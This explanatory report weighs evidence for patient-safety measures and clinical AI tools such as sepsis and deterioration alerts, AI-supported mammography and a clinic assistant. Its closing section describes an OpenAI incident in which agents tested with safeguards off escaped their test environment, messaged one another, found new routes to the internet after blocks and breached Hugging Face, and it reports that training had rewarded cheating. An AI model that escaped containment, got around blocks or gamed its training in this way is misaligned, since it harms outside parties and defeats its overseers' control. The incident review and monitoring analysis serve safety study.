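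It is also uncertain how well methods from other industries carry over. Macrae and Stewart (2019), in *Can we import improvements from industry to healthcare?*, think healthcare has more to learn from aviation and other fields, but warn that oversimplified success stories annoy clinicians, who know how different their work is. A 2026 review, *Implementation of safety management systems (SMS) in healthcare*, looked at national approaches to safety in several high-income countries. Only the Dutch programme was explicitly built on the management systems that high-risk industries use, and it was also the only one to show some evidence of improvement over time. This gives the third step some support, but the support is weak because it comes from one country and there was no comparison group.

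### When a good idea fails

Shojania argues that even measures that seem obviously good need testing, because a hospital still has to know how to get people to carry them out. Everyone agrees that clinicians should wash their hands, yet programmes to make them do it more often have had modest results at best.

Shojania gives the example of concentrated potassium chloride, which can stop a patient's heart if a nurse mistakes it for another drug. Many hospitals removed it from the wards and kept it only in the pharmacy. This is a forcing function, a change meant to make an error impossible instead of relying on people to avoid it. At one hospital, the pharmacy could not supply patients with potassium solutions fast enough, so ward staff began to hide supplies and pharmacists had to hunt for them. Intensive care units, which still had the drug, began to pass it to the wards informally. Shojania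 thinks the wards became more dangerous than before, because staff were now handling the drug with no controls.

The story shows that a safety measure based on a sound principle can still fail. Hardly anyone on the wards had ever seen the fatal error, so most people there experienced the measure only as a nuisance. However, the story covers one hospital and gives no injury figures, so it does not show that removing potassium chloride usually does harm. The committee's bands are less likely to cause hoarding, but they could fail in some other way that seems obvious only afterwards.

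Safety measures can also have medical side effects. Shojania and his colleagues reviewed 66 trials of programmes to improve diabetes care. Only 12 reported how often patients' blood sugar fell too low, a predictable risk of stricter treatment. In seven of those 12, it happened more often in the programme group. The other 54 trials may have had the same problem, but readers cannot tell from the published results.

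Even a harmless safety measure uses resources that could go to other measures. Shojania cites an estimate that, to be worth their cost, shorter hours for junior doctors would have to improve care more than any published safety measure had. Hospitals could spend the same money on more nurses or pharmacists, which he considers better supported by evidence.

People who design a safety measure tend to expect it to work, a form of optimism bias. The bias does most damage when it leaves them seeing no need to check. Anthony and colleagues (2011) combined five measures against wound infections after bowel surgery, each supported by some evidence, and tested the package in a randomised trial. Infections occurred in 45 per cent of patients who received the package and 24 per cent of those who received standard care. Without a control group, the surgeons might have blamed the high infection rate on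 a run of difficult cases.

### Snails and evangelists

*How should we evaluate improvement interventions?* (Martin, 2021) describes two camps, "snails" and "evangelists", names that date from a 1970s dispute over disease screening. Snails want improvement projects to meet the same standard of evidence as other treatments before hospitals adopt them widely. Evangelists think these projects are less likely to do harm, and less suited to trials because they have many parts, depend on local conditions and change as staff learn.

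Each camp has moral as well as technical reasons for its position, which may be why the dispute has lasted so long. Snails think it is wrong to expose patients to an untested measure and to spend money on it that could have helped someone else. Evangelists think it is wrong to leave patients in a system that everyone knows is dangerous when staff could start improving it today and learn from the results. More data will not settle which of these mistakes is worse.

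The evidence needed may depend on what it is for. In her written answers for the same workshop, Trish Greenhalgh, a health researcher in London, distinguished research from evaluation. Research aims at conclusions that hold elsewhere, while evaluation informs a particular decision and takes local politics and values into account. She thinks people who study improvement run into trouble when they look for general truths about what works. Her advice suits the hospital that wants the bands this month, but not a national body, which needs the general claim.

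Local evaluation can also be too weak for its purpose. Martin points out that small teams with little money or expertise run many projects, and that people do not agree on what evaluation would be good enough for such projects. *Improvement Science Meets Improvement Scholarship* quotes a related concern that hospitals may reward projects that quickly create an impression of improvement over the slower work of learning how to improve.

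### Standards for rating evidence and for acting on it

Many guideline panels rate evidence with GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Reviewers judge each outcome separately and rate their certainty about the effect as high, moderate, low or very low. In the usual version, evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from other studies starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for any of five problems:

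- a high risk of bias in the studies;
- results that conflict with one another;
- patients, measures or outcomes that differ from those in question;
- wide confidence intervals;
- signs that unfavourable studies remain unpublished.

Reviewers using GRADE can raise the rating of non-randomised evidence if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if the remaining confounding would have made it look smaller. Michigan's infection rate fell by 82 per cent, a ratio of 0.18, and a ratio below 0.2 can raise the rating by two levels, in this case from low to high. But reviewers should do this only if the study has no other serious weakness. The Michigan study had no control group, and Shojania and Thomas point out that its infection counts depended on how often doctors chose to take blood cultures, and that about 40 per cent of the potential months of data were missing. A careful panel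 would probably leave the rating at low or reduce it further.

GRADE separates certainty about the evidence from the decision to act. After rating the evidence, a panel considers harms, costs and what patients value, then makes a strong or weak recommendation. It may occasionally make a strong recommendation on low-certainty evidence, for example when patients are likely to die without treatment. A panel can therefore recommend that hospitals adopt a measure while acknowledging that nobody knows how well it works, which allows much of what Leape and colleagues wanted.

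The later editions of *Making Health Care Safer* moved in this direction. For the second, in 2013, a team that included Shekelle reviewed 41 practices. An expert panel strongly encouraged hospitals to adopt ten of the practices and encouraged the adoption of 12 more. The panel considered the evidence of benefit together with the risk of harm, the cost and the difficulty of introducing each practice. One of the ten was a ban on hazardous abbreviations, such as "U" for units, which a nurse can misread as a zero. The evidence for the ban was weak, but it cost little and was unlikely to hurt anyone. The third edition, in 2020, covered 47 practices. In 2023, AHRQ began to publish the fourth as a series of shorter reviews, which it can update more easily.

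Reviews need updating. AHRQ's summary of the first edition by Shojania and colleagues warns that such reports have a limited shelf life. For example, one of the report's top 11 practices was giving beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart, around the time of surgery. In 2008, the POISE trial tested one of these drugs in 8,351 patients having operations other than heart surgery. For every 1,000 patients treated, about 15 fewer had a heart attack, but eight more died and five more had a stroke. People who wait for formal evidence before acting can also be wrong if they rely on a few small trials.

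The UK Medical Research Council's framework for complex interventions helps researchers plan studies but doesn't set a standard of evidence that a measure must meet. Its 2021 version, written with NIHR, has four phases: developing or choosing a measure, testing whether a study is feasible, evaluating the measure, and putting it into practice. Researchers can move back and forth between them. At every phase, they should ask how the measure is supposed to work, how local conditions affect it, what they are most uncertain about, and whether the benefits justify the cost. For the bands, a feasibility study might show that serious errors are too rare to use as an outcome, before 60 hospitals spend a year counting them.

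SQUIRE 2.0 (2015) is a reporting guideline for articles about quality improvement. Its 18 items cover why the authors started, what they did, what they found and what they think it means. Authors should describe the measure in enough detail for others to repeat it, explain how they tried to establish that it caused the results, and report missing data and unintended effects. An article can meet these requirements even if the measure failed or the comparison was poor, provided the authors report this. Following SQUIRE makes a study easier to judge, but doesn't show that the measure works. The same is true of the reporting guidelines for trials, including those for trials of AI tools.

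Organisations also have their own rules for deciding what to adopt. In the workshop papers, Paul Wallace described how Kaiser Permanente, a US health system with eight regions, chose which local innovations to spread. It looked for evidence good enough to publish, a return within two or three years, a successful pilot that other sites had already copied, a plan for measurement and senior managers willing to pay. These requirements filter out many weak ideas, but Wallace did not list a control group among them. Without one, a pilot could appear to succeed, and other sites could copy it, when results were improving generally for unrelated reasons.

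### Whether a hospital may test a measure on its patients

Research on patients usually requires approval from an ethics board and informed consent. In the United States, a hospital that changes its routine care to improve it needs neither. The Michigan programme combined research with routine improvement. Hospitals introduced well-known precautions, and researchers at Johns Hopkins collected and published infection rates. The university's ethics board had judged the project exempt from full review.

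After a complaint, the federal Office for Human Research Protections concluded in 2007 that the project was research on human subjects, and that ethics boards should have reviewed it fully and considered whether patients and staff needed to give consent. The researchers stopped collecting data. After public criticism, the office announced in February 2008 that the Michigan hospitals could continue because they were now using the precautions as ordinary care. It added that the original study would probably have qualified for a quick review and a waiver of patients' consent.

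The office had reason to be cautious, because researchers want publishable results and a board with no stake in the project can spot risks that they overlook. But under the ruling, a hospital could have introduced the same precautions without permission if it had never tried to find out whether they worked. Patients would have faced the same risk, and the hospital would have learned less. It would make more sense to base the level of review on the risk that a project adds to ordinary care. Coloured bands add little risk, whether or not anyone counts the errors.

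Public attitudes may also discourage testing. Meyer and colleagues (2019) ran 16 studies with 5,873 people, in which some participants judged a policy and others judged an experiment that compared two policies. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow the precautions for central lines. Participants mostly found it acceptable when he printed the precautions on doctors' badges, and when he put them on a poster. More participants objected when he randomly assigned patients to doctors with the badge or rooms with the poster, and planned to keep whichever saved more lives. The researchers found similar objections among healthcare professionals.

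Critics suggested the simpler explanation that a poster may seem fine on its own but inferior once someone mentions the badge. Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2020) found that people disliked corporate experiments no more than the worse of the two options. Heck and colleagues (2020) had each participant judge both policies and the experiment, and some objected to the experiment even though they approved of both policies. The studies used short written scenarios, so they cannot show how patients would react in a real hospital where someone explained the reasons.

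A stepped-wedge trial avoids part of the objection. If the supplier can deliver bands to only 20 hospitals a month, some hospitals have to wait anyway, and choosing the order by lot is at least as fair as serving the largest first.

### Evidence in proportion to the stakes

Shojania accepts that a single hospital may try a promising idea on scant evidence, such as anecdotes or plausibility, but he objects when such an idea becomes a condition of accreditation or payment for everyone. A broader rule would extend this distinction by requiring stronger evidence when a measure costs more, is harder to reverse, could do more harm or will reach more patients.

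A rough calculation shows why cost and reversibility matter. Suppose the bands and an alarm system each have a 50 per cent chance of working. The bands cost a hospital £1,000 a year and, if they work, prevent harm it values at £20,000 a year. The alarm system costs £100,000 a year and, if it works, prevents harm worth £240,000 a year. Assuming that a two-year study is free and gives the right answer, each hospital can expect the following average net benefit over ten years.

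| Decision | Bands | Alarm system |
|---|---|---|
| Introduce everywhere now and never test | £90,000 | £200,000 |
| Wait two years for a study elsewhere, then introduce only if it works | £76,000 | £560,000 |
| Introduce in half the hospitals, compare for two years, then decide for all | £85,000 | £580,000 |

Waiting loses more than it saves for the bands, because a useless band wastes only £1,000 a year. Introducing the alarm system everywhere without a test has a positive expected benefit, but it is still the worst choice. Starting with half the hospitals is best, but only if they can switch the alarms off. If a long contract forced them to keep a useless system for the other eight years, the average benefit would drop from £580,000 to £380,000, and waiting would be better.

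Feeding tubes that do not fit intravenous lines are a cheap forcing device. Under this rule, a single hospital can adopt them without a trial because staff can test the connection by hand. Removing potassium chloride also looks cheap, and the hospital can reverse it in a day, but a patient who needs potassium urgently could die while the pharmacy prepares it. Before the change, the hospital should therefore measure how long the pharmacy takes to deliver, and afterwards it should search the cupboards for hidden supplies. The rule works only if someone has asked how the measure could go wrong, since a cheap measure can still be risky.

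A national alarm system for patients who are deteriorating is a much harder case. If a country has 100,000 occupied beds, the software sends one alert a day for every ten patients, and each alert takes a nurse six minutes, nurses spend 1,000 hours a day on alerts. That is the work of about 220 full-time nurses, and it takes time from other patients. Nurses may also start to ignore the alerts if most are false. Once a government has bought the system for every hospital, there is no comparison group left, so the rule would require a randomised comparison in ordinary hospitals before a national purchase, counting deaths and the effect on other patients. The SCREEN trial of sepsis alerts provides some of this evidence, but its result depends on a large adjustment for the pandemic, so a staged introduction in random order would still be worthwhile.

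Organisations can bypass the rule in two ways, even unintentionally. First, hundreds of hospitals may each make a modest local decision that adds up to a national roll-out nobody evaluated. Medical emergency teams spread in much this way. Second, the people who estimate a measure's cost and harm are often those who want it, so their estimates will tend to be low. A national body could address the first problem by tracking how many hospitals have adopted a measure, and the second by asking someone outside the project to list the possible harms.

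A health service may be right to act, as it may have been with Martha's Rule, but may not yet have the evidence to claim success. *Burnout and patient safety*, a 2026 review of a different part of the field, suggests asking what claims the evidence warrants, instead of the usual question of which measure it supports. The table below applies that question to five common wordings of claims. It is a synthesis of the evidence discussed so far, not a published standard.

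| Wording | Least evidence that supports it | In the case of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| "Introduced" | A dated record that the measure is in place, checked on site | A pharmacist has looked in the drug cupboard and found the bands |
| "Used as intended" | Observation or audit of a fair sample of occasions, nights included, against a definition written beforehand | Observers see nurses read both the band and the drug name |
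| "Harm fell afterwards" | An outcome measure that staff counted in the same way before and after, with enough events to make chance an unlikely explanation | Injuries from wrong drugs fell over several years of consistent record review |
| "Reduced harm here" | A credible estimate of the counterfactual, from random assignment or from similar places without the measure. A sudden, very large change from a stable baseline can be enough if someone has confirmed the mechanism and ruled out changes in counting | Injuries fell by clearly more than in similar hospitals that kept the old labels, and had followed the same trend before |
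| "Reduces harm generally" | Consistent results from controlled studies, preferably randomised, in varied hospitals without unusual support, with use and side effects measured | Several trials in different kinds of hospital find fewer injuries with the bands, and no new errors that cancel out the benefit |

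## How hospitals evaluate AI tools

Hospitals increasingly use AI tools as safety measures. In 2024, 71 per cent of US hospitals had predictive AI connected to their electronic records, up from 66 per cent a year earlier, according to *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025). They used it most often to predict which inpatients were likely to get worse. Unlike with a coloured band, a hospital can learn a lot about such a tool before any nurse sees an alert by running it on last year's patient records.

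### From past data to routine use

Suppose the hospital with the coloured bands wants software that scores each patient's risk of deteriorating within 12 hours and alerts the emergency team when the score is high. It would usually start by running the software on the records of past patients whose outcomes are known. If the software was developed elsewhere, this is called external validation. Testing on past records is cheap and can quickly expose an inaccurate tool. But those records can include information that staff did not have at the time, such as a blood result timestamped 8 a.m. that did not reach the ward until 11 a.m.

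In a silent trial, the software scores current patients but staff don't see the results. The hospital learns whether the data arrive in time and how many alerts staff would get per shift. The SCREEN trial of sepsis alerts began with two silent months. According to Becker's Hospital Review, RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, checked how often its deterioration alerts fired and for which patients, found them too sensitive and adjusted them. A silent trial cannot show whether the alerts would help anyone, since nurses might ignore them or already know which patients are in trouble. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) argue in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that a model can predict an outcome accurately without its use improving that outcome.

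Next, a few clinicians can use the tool on real patients in a small trial, with researchers watching and someone ready to step in. The trial can reveal practical problems, such as that doctors misread the score or that the score disappears when a patient changes wards. It will be too small to detect a change in deaths, and volunteers with a researcher beside them may use the tool better than their colleagues would.

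A randomised trial can show whether patients do better with an AI tool than without it. Like trials of other safety measures, it may miss rare harms, and the vendor may have replaced the tested version by the time the results appear.

After adopting a tool, the hospital should keep monitoring it, because its accuracy can decline when the patients, laboratory equipment or record system change. Accuracy is hard to measure once staff act on the alerts, because treatment can prevent the deterioration that the tool predicted. For example, a tool might flag 100 patients, 30 of whom would deteriorate without help. If staff respond with early treatment that prevents 15 of these cases, the share of alerts that appear correct falls from 30 to 15 per cent, even though the tool is as accurate as before.

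### How many hospitals check their models

In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (2025), Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of US hospitals and found that 65 per cent used predictive models. Of the hospitals that did, 61 per cent had tested the models for accuracy on their own patients and 44 per cent for bias, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers: Hospitals Need to Improve Accuracy, Bias Measurement in AI*. Hospitals with more money and technical expertise were more likely to run such tests, according to the University of Minnesota, where Nong works.

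Bias needs a separate check because a model's average performance can hide poor performance in a smaller group. A model that catches 80 per cent of cases in a group that makes up nine tenths of patients, and 40 per cent in everyone else, still catches 76 per cent overall if both groups fall ill equally often.

Chang and colleagues report that, in the 2024 survey, the share of hospitals with predictive AI that checked all or most of their models rose from 63 to 71 per cent for accuracy and from 44 to 57 per cent for bias. The survey's overall totals are higher because they include hospitals that checked only some or a few of their models. By that measure, 82 per cent evaluated for accuracy, 74 per cent evaluated for bias and 79 per cent monitored or evaluated their AI after introduction. Nong and colleagues' figures are close to the earlier 63 and 44 per cent, so they probably used the stricter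 definition. Comparing their 61 per cent for accuracy with the 2024 total of 82 per cent would therefore make the reported improvement look much larger than it was.

The answers came from one person at each hospital, typically the chief information officer, and about half of the hospitals replied. In 2024, 15 per cent of users didn't know whether anyone had checked accuracy, and 21 per cent didn't know whether anyone had checked for bias. The published results also don't show how hospitals ran their checks, which could be anything from a review of 50 records to a year-long silent trial.

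### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, the leading US vendor of hospital records software, released a model in 2018 to warn staff that a patient might be developing sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect.

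Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used proprietary sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 7 per cent of which involved sepsis (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). They measured an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they used, the model caught 33 per cent of sepsis cases, and 12 per cent of its alerts were correct (summarised in *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*). Staff would have had to respond to about 7,000 alerts to find some 840 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. Doctors had failed to give timely antibiotics to only 183 of the patients the model caught, so the alert would have added little for most of the others.

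Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. Epic and the Michigan researchers disagreed partly about what counts as sepsis. Epic had relied on billing codes, while the researchers used clinical signs. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that billing codes were too imprecise to be useful to doctors or patients.

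The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the score could rise for patients whose doctors needed no warning. In a test on past data, flagging these patients would still count as a success. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs elsewhere ranging from 0.47 to 0.83, so a hospital could not safely rely on another hospital's validation, whether good or bad.

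Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It used a different statistical method, and hospitals could adjust it to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems after the systems switched to the new version. The old model kept running silently, so the researchers could compare both versions on the same patients.

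| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC of the new version | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which it catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of a reliable early score | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site and threshold. The old version's AUCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But about three quarters or more of the patients flagged by the new version never developed sepsis. Local testing also matters for setting thresholds, because Michigan would have missed well over the intended 40 per cent of cases if it had used Emory's cut-off of 37.

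The last row of the table is a reason to read the AUCs with care. Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour in hospital unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. At Michigan, these patients made up almost a third of all sepsis cases, and the model could not reliably predict their sepsis.

The alerts may also have affected which patients were counted as having sepsis. The researchers counted a patient only if staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics, and an alert can prompt both. They found no change in the overall sepsis rate after the switch, which makes a large bias less likely. Every site had adjusted the model to its own patients, so the results may not apply to hospitals that skip this step. The researchers did not design the study to test whether fewer patients died.

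External validation probably contributed to the better model, but more than 100 organisations were still using the original in August 2025, four years after the unfavourable Michigan study. At that time, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version.

### AI support in Swedish breast screening

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, AI software gave each mammogram a cancer risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also marked suspicious areas, as Lund University explains. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this system or to the usual two readers between April 2021 and December 2022.

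In the trial's first results, screening with AI required 44 per cent fewer readings and found 29 per cent more cancers, according to ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). Finding more cancers doesn't necessarily reduce harm, since some of the additional ones might have grown too slowly to trouble the women. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose between screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last round.

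Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published this result in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance. The margin was 20 per cent, and the upper limit of the confidence interval, an 18 per cent increase, fell just inside it.

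The trial supports the claim that hospitals can save radiologists' time without a large rise in missed cancers. It does not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the difference it found could easily be chance (p = 0.41). The news site ecancer nevertheless reported that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years.

Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent, with no increase in false alarms. This is weaker evidence of benefit than it may appear, because sensitivity rises when screening finds more cancers, even if it misses just as many. The published rates imply that screening detected about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. If interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds, had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, sensitivity would still have reached 78 per cent. About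 two thirds of the gain would therefore have occurred without any fall in missed cancers. Some of the additional 1.4 cancers per 1,000 would probably have been found at the next screening round, and some might never have caused symptoms. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89), which is encouraging, but it will take years to learn whether fewer women die.

### A language-model assistant in Kenyan clinics

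Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI to build AI Consult, an assistant based on a large language model. It reads the clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal warns of a possible safety problem, but the clinician still makes the decision. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared visits by clinicians who had access to AI Consult with visits by clinicians who did not, covering 39,849 visits at 15 clinics.

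Independent physicians reviewed the records of 5,666 of these visits. They found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the assistant. That is one diagnostic error avoided in about 18 visits and one treatment error in about 14. To get this result, the clinics had to coach staff and follow up on whether they responded to the warnings.

Patients in the AI group did not clearly recover better. When the clinics contacted them afterwards, 3.8 per cent in the AI group and 4.3 per cent in the other group said they were not feeling better, but the difference was not statistically significant. If it were real, a trial would need about 24,000 patients per arm for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, even ignoring clustering by clinician. The study had about 40,000 visits in total, so it could easily have missed a benefit of this size.

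Other explanations are less favourable. Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better whatever the clinician does, so many of the errors may have little effect on recovery. The reviewers also judged written notes, so an assistant that prompted a clinician to write down a question she had already asked would appear to prevent an error. OpenAI, which supplied the model, helped to run the study. By the standards of the field, the study is good evidence that the assistant improves what clinicians do, but showing that it makes patients healthier would take a larger study of outcomes.

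### Automatic alerts and deaths in hospital

RWJBarnabas Health sent automatic alerts directly to rapid response teams (the US name for medical emergency teams) when a patient entered the highest-risk category of the Epic Deterioration Index, a score that the record system recalculates every 15 minutes. Nahass and colleagues published the results in *NEJM AI* in 2026. According to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*, the study covered 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. After the hospitals introduced the system, the share of these patients who died fell from 23.1 to 18.6 per cent, and the share of stays with a team visit rose from 25.3 to 37.5 per cent.

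The announcement describes the system as "contributing to fewer deaths". Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, uses more cautious wording. This suits a comparison of patients before and after a change, since deaths may have been falling for other reasons. The group also trained its staff and added alerts to the records, and the researchers credit the combination of measures. The group was still moving its hospitals to Epic's record system when it began testing the index.

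The raw figures imply a 24 per cent fall in the odds of death. After risk adjustment the fall was 18 per cent, so the later patients were probably somewhat less ill. Risk adjustment can only account for differences that appear in the records.

The death rate among high-risk patients could also fall simply because more patients were classed as high-risk. In an invented example, 1,000 patients reached the highest category before the change and 231 of them died. If nurses then recorded vital signs more often, and this pushed 242 more patients over the threshold who were never in danger, the death rate would fall from 23.1 per cent to 18.6 per cent (231 in 1,242) without anyone being saved. Risk adjustment would correct for some of this. The hospitals could check for it by reporting deaths among all their patients, including those never flagged.

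The adjusted result corresponds to about 3.3 fewer deaths per 100 high-risk patients, and the team made 12.2 more visits per 100. If only the extra visits saved lives, more than one in four of them would have had to prevent a death. Earlier visits may also have helped patients whom the team would have seen anyway, but the true benefit is probably smaller than the headline figure.

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) evaluated the same index with a stronger design, regression discontinuity, which compares patients who score just above the alert threshold with those just below it. The two groups should be almost equally ill, so a sudden difference in outcomes at the threshold is probably due to the alert. Escalations of care, such as transfers to intensive care, were 10.4 percentage points less common just above the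 threshold, but deaths did not fall, according to The Hospitalist. The method provides little evidence about the sickest patients, who score far above the threshold and may have the most to gain.

Other studies show how much depends on the choice of comparison group:

- Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes a non-randomised study of 2,740 patients in which the software produced alerts for everyone but sent them for only one group. The silent alerts identified similar patients for comparison, although the two groups may have differed in other ways.
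- *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* compared 1,409 patients whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours of an alert with 1,497 whom they did not. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06 and 2.07 per cent, or about 15 and 31 patients. But a patient whose heart stopped before anyone could respond would fall into the second group. Eight such patients would be enough to account for the whole difference.
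- A cluster randomised trial in 74 hospital units tested software that looks for signs of concern in nurses' notes. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55 per cent of patients died in units with the software and 0.95 per cent in the others.

The trial in 74 units is the best evidence here that an AI warning can save lives, though it tested different software from that used in New Jersey. A stepped-wedge trial of cardiac-arrest alerts, described in the protocol *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*, should provide more randomised evidence.

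### What reports of AI studies should include

Three reporting guidelines cover different stages of clinical evaluation. DECIDE-AI (2022) is for small early studies with real patients, SPIRIT-AI (2020) is for trial protocols, and CONSORT-AI (2020) is for trial results. SPIRIT-AI adds 15 items to the ordinary guideline for protocols, and CONSORT-AI adds 14 to the one for results.

Under CONSORT-AI, researchers should state which version of the software they tested, what data it needed and how they handled data that were missing or of poor quality. They should explain how the tool fitted into the hospital's systems, what skills its users needed and how its output affected decisions. They should also analyse the tool's errors, or explain why they did not. A model can perform well on average but fail on every patient with a pacemaker, for example, and readers cannot discover this from a death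 rate. Under DECIDE-AI, researchers should also report how users' performance changed as they gained experience, and whether the software was modified during the study.

The version of a tool matters because the same name can cover different products. "The Epic Sepsis Model", for example, can refer to either of two very different ones. Even the version number may not be enough to identify which model was tested, since hospitals adjust the second version to their own patients.

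Plana and colleagues (2022) reviewed 41 randomised trials of machine learning in healthcare. None met every item in the CONSORT-AI reporting guideline, though some predate it. In 38 of the trials, the researchers did not analyse the tool's errors, so readers cannot tell where the software went wrong.

### Updates and monitoring after approval

A vendor can change an AI model every few months, whereas a medicine stays the same after approval. In the United States, a manufacturer normally has to return to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of a medical device. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application instead. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, their risks and how it will test each one.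 Once the FDA has approved the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024.

This saves time, and it forces the manufacturer to set its tests before it sees the results. However, the tests may cover only accuracy. If a trial has shown that one version reduces deaths, a more accurate later version will probably reduce them too, but not if it sends twice as many alerts and nurses stop responding.

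US rules for monitoring are less developed. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, but they have no general duty to publish how accurate an AI device remains in ordinary hospitals. In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure that accuracy. Some tools are never reviewed by the FDA. Epic's first sepsis model, for example, spread to hundreds of hospitals without FDA clearance.

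The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) joined the FDA and Health Canada in publishing principles for change plans in 2023, and has proposed adding such plans to UK law. It also runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which manufacturers and regulators try out ways to test AI devices. Its monitoring rules for Great Britain became stricter in June 2025. Manufacturers of medical devices, including software, must now collect and analyse data on their products throughout their use, and report serious incidents within 15 days instead of 30.

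Incident reports are a poor way to detect an inaccurate prediction model. When software fails to flag a patient with sepsis, staff see only a patient whose sepsis they recognised late, which also happens without software. The Michigan researchers found the missed cases because they compared every patient's scores, flagged or not, with what happened to that patient.

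## How AI developers judge their own safety measures

AI developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter what users send, monitor what models do and limit which computers the models can reach. They judge these measures with the same kinds of evidence as hospitals: reviews after incidents, figures from before and after a change, and controlled comparisons. Controlled comparisons are much easier for developers than for hospitals, which cannot copy a ward and try the coloured bands on one of the copies. A developer can copy a model, retrain one copy and run the same thousand tests on both, though these tests nearly always measure the model's behaviour rather than harm to people.

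### OpenAI's review of the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could hack. The models worked as agents, able to use software tools and carry out long tasks by themselves. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on a closed test environment to keep them off the internet. The agents escaped the test environment, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it with the breach on 20 July.

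In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes several earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 and 6 July, after the agents' activity had knocked out an internal service, OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about. Many hospitals would have closed the case at that point. OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet by a different route, and OpenAI took another 11 days to notice that the fix had failed.

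OpenAI's search for causes used far more data than a hospital investigation can. It reviewed millions of records of earlier training and testing, including the reasoning that models write out before they act (their chains of thought). It found that training had sometimes rewarded cheating, and that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible. These made up 22 per cent of the tasks but 93 per cent of those that agents discussed with one another. This pattern is better evidence than a panel's opinion, but it doesn't prove that unsolvable tasks caused the breach. Agents may have worked longer on hard tasks, which would have given them more time to find other agents. OpenAI could test the explanation by removing the unsolved tasks and running the rest again in a secure environment.

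OpenAI announced changes in four areas: isolation of its research systems, monitoring, training and incident response. Several, such as sealed test environments, would rank as strong on the hospital action hierarchy. Some changes also have goals that OpenAI can check. Monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they should pause the activity. OpenAI also plans to have its own models attack the new controls regularly to find weaknesses.

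All these goals concern process or the strength of individual controls. OpenAI sets no target for the number of incidents and does not explain how it will check whether they become rarer. It has a possible baseline, because its reviewers measured how often agents probed forbidden systems during an earlier training run. If it measured this behaviour the same way in later runs, it could at least see whether the rate had fallen.

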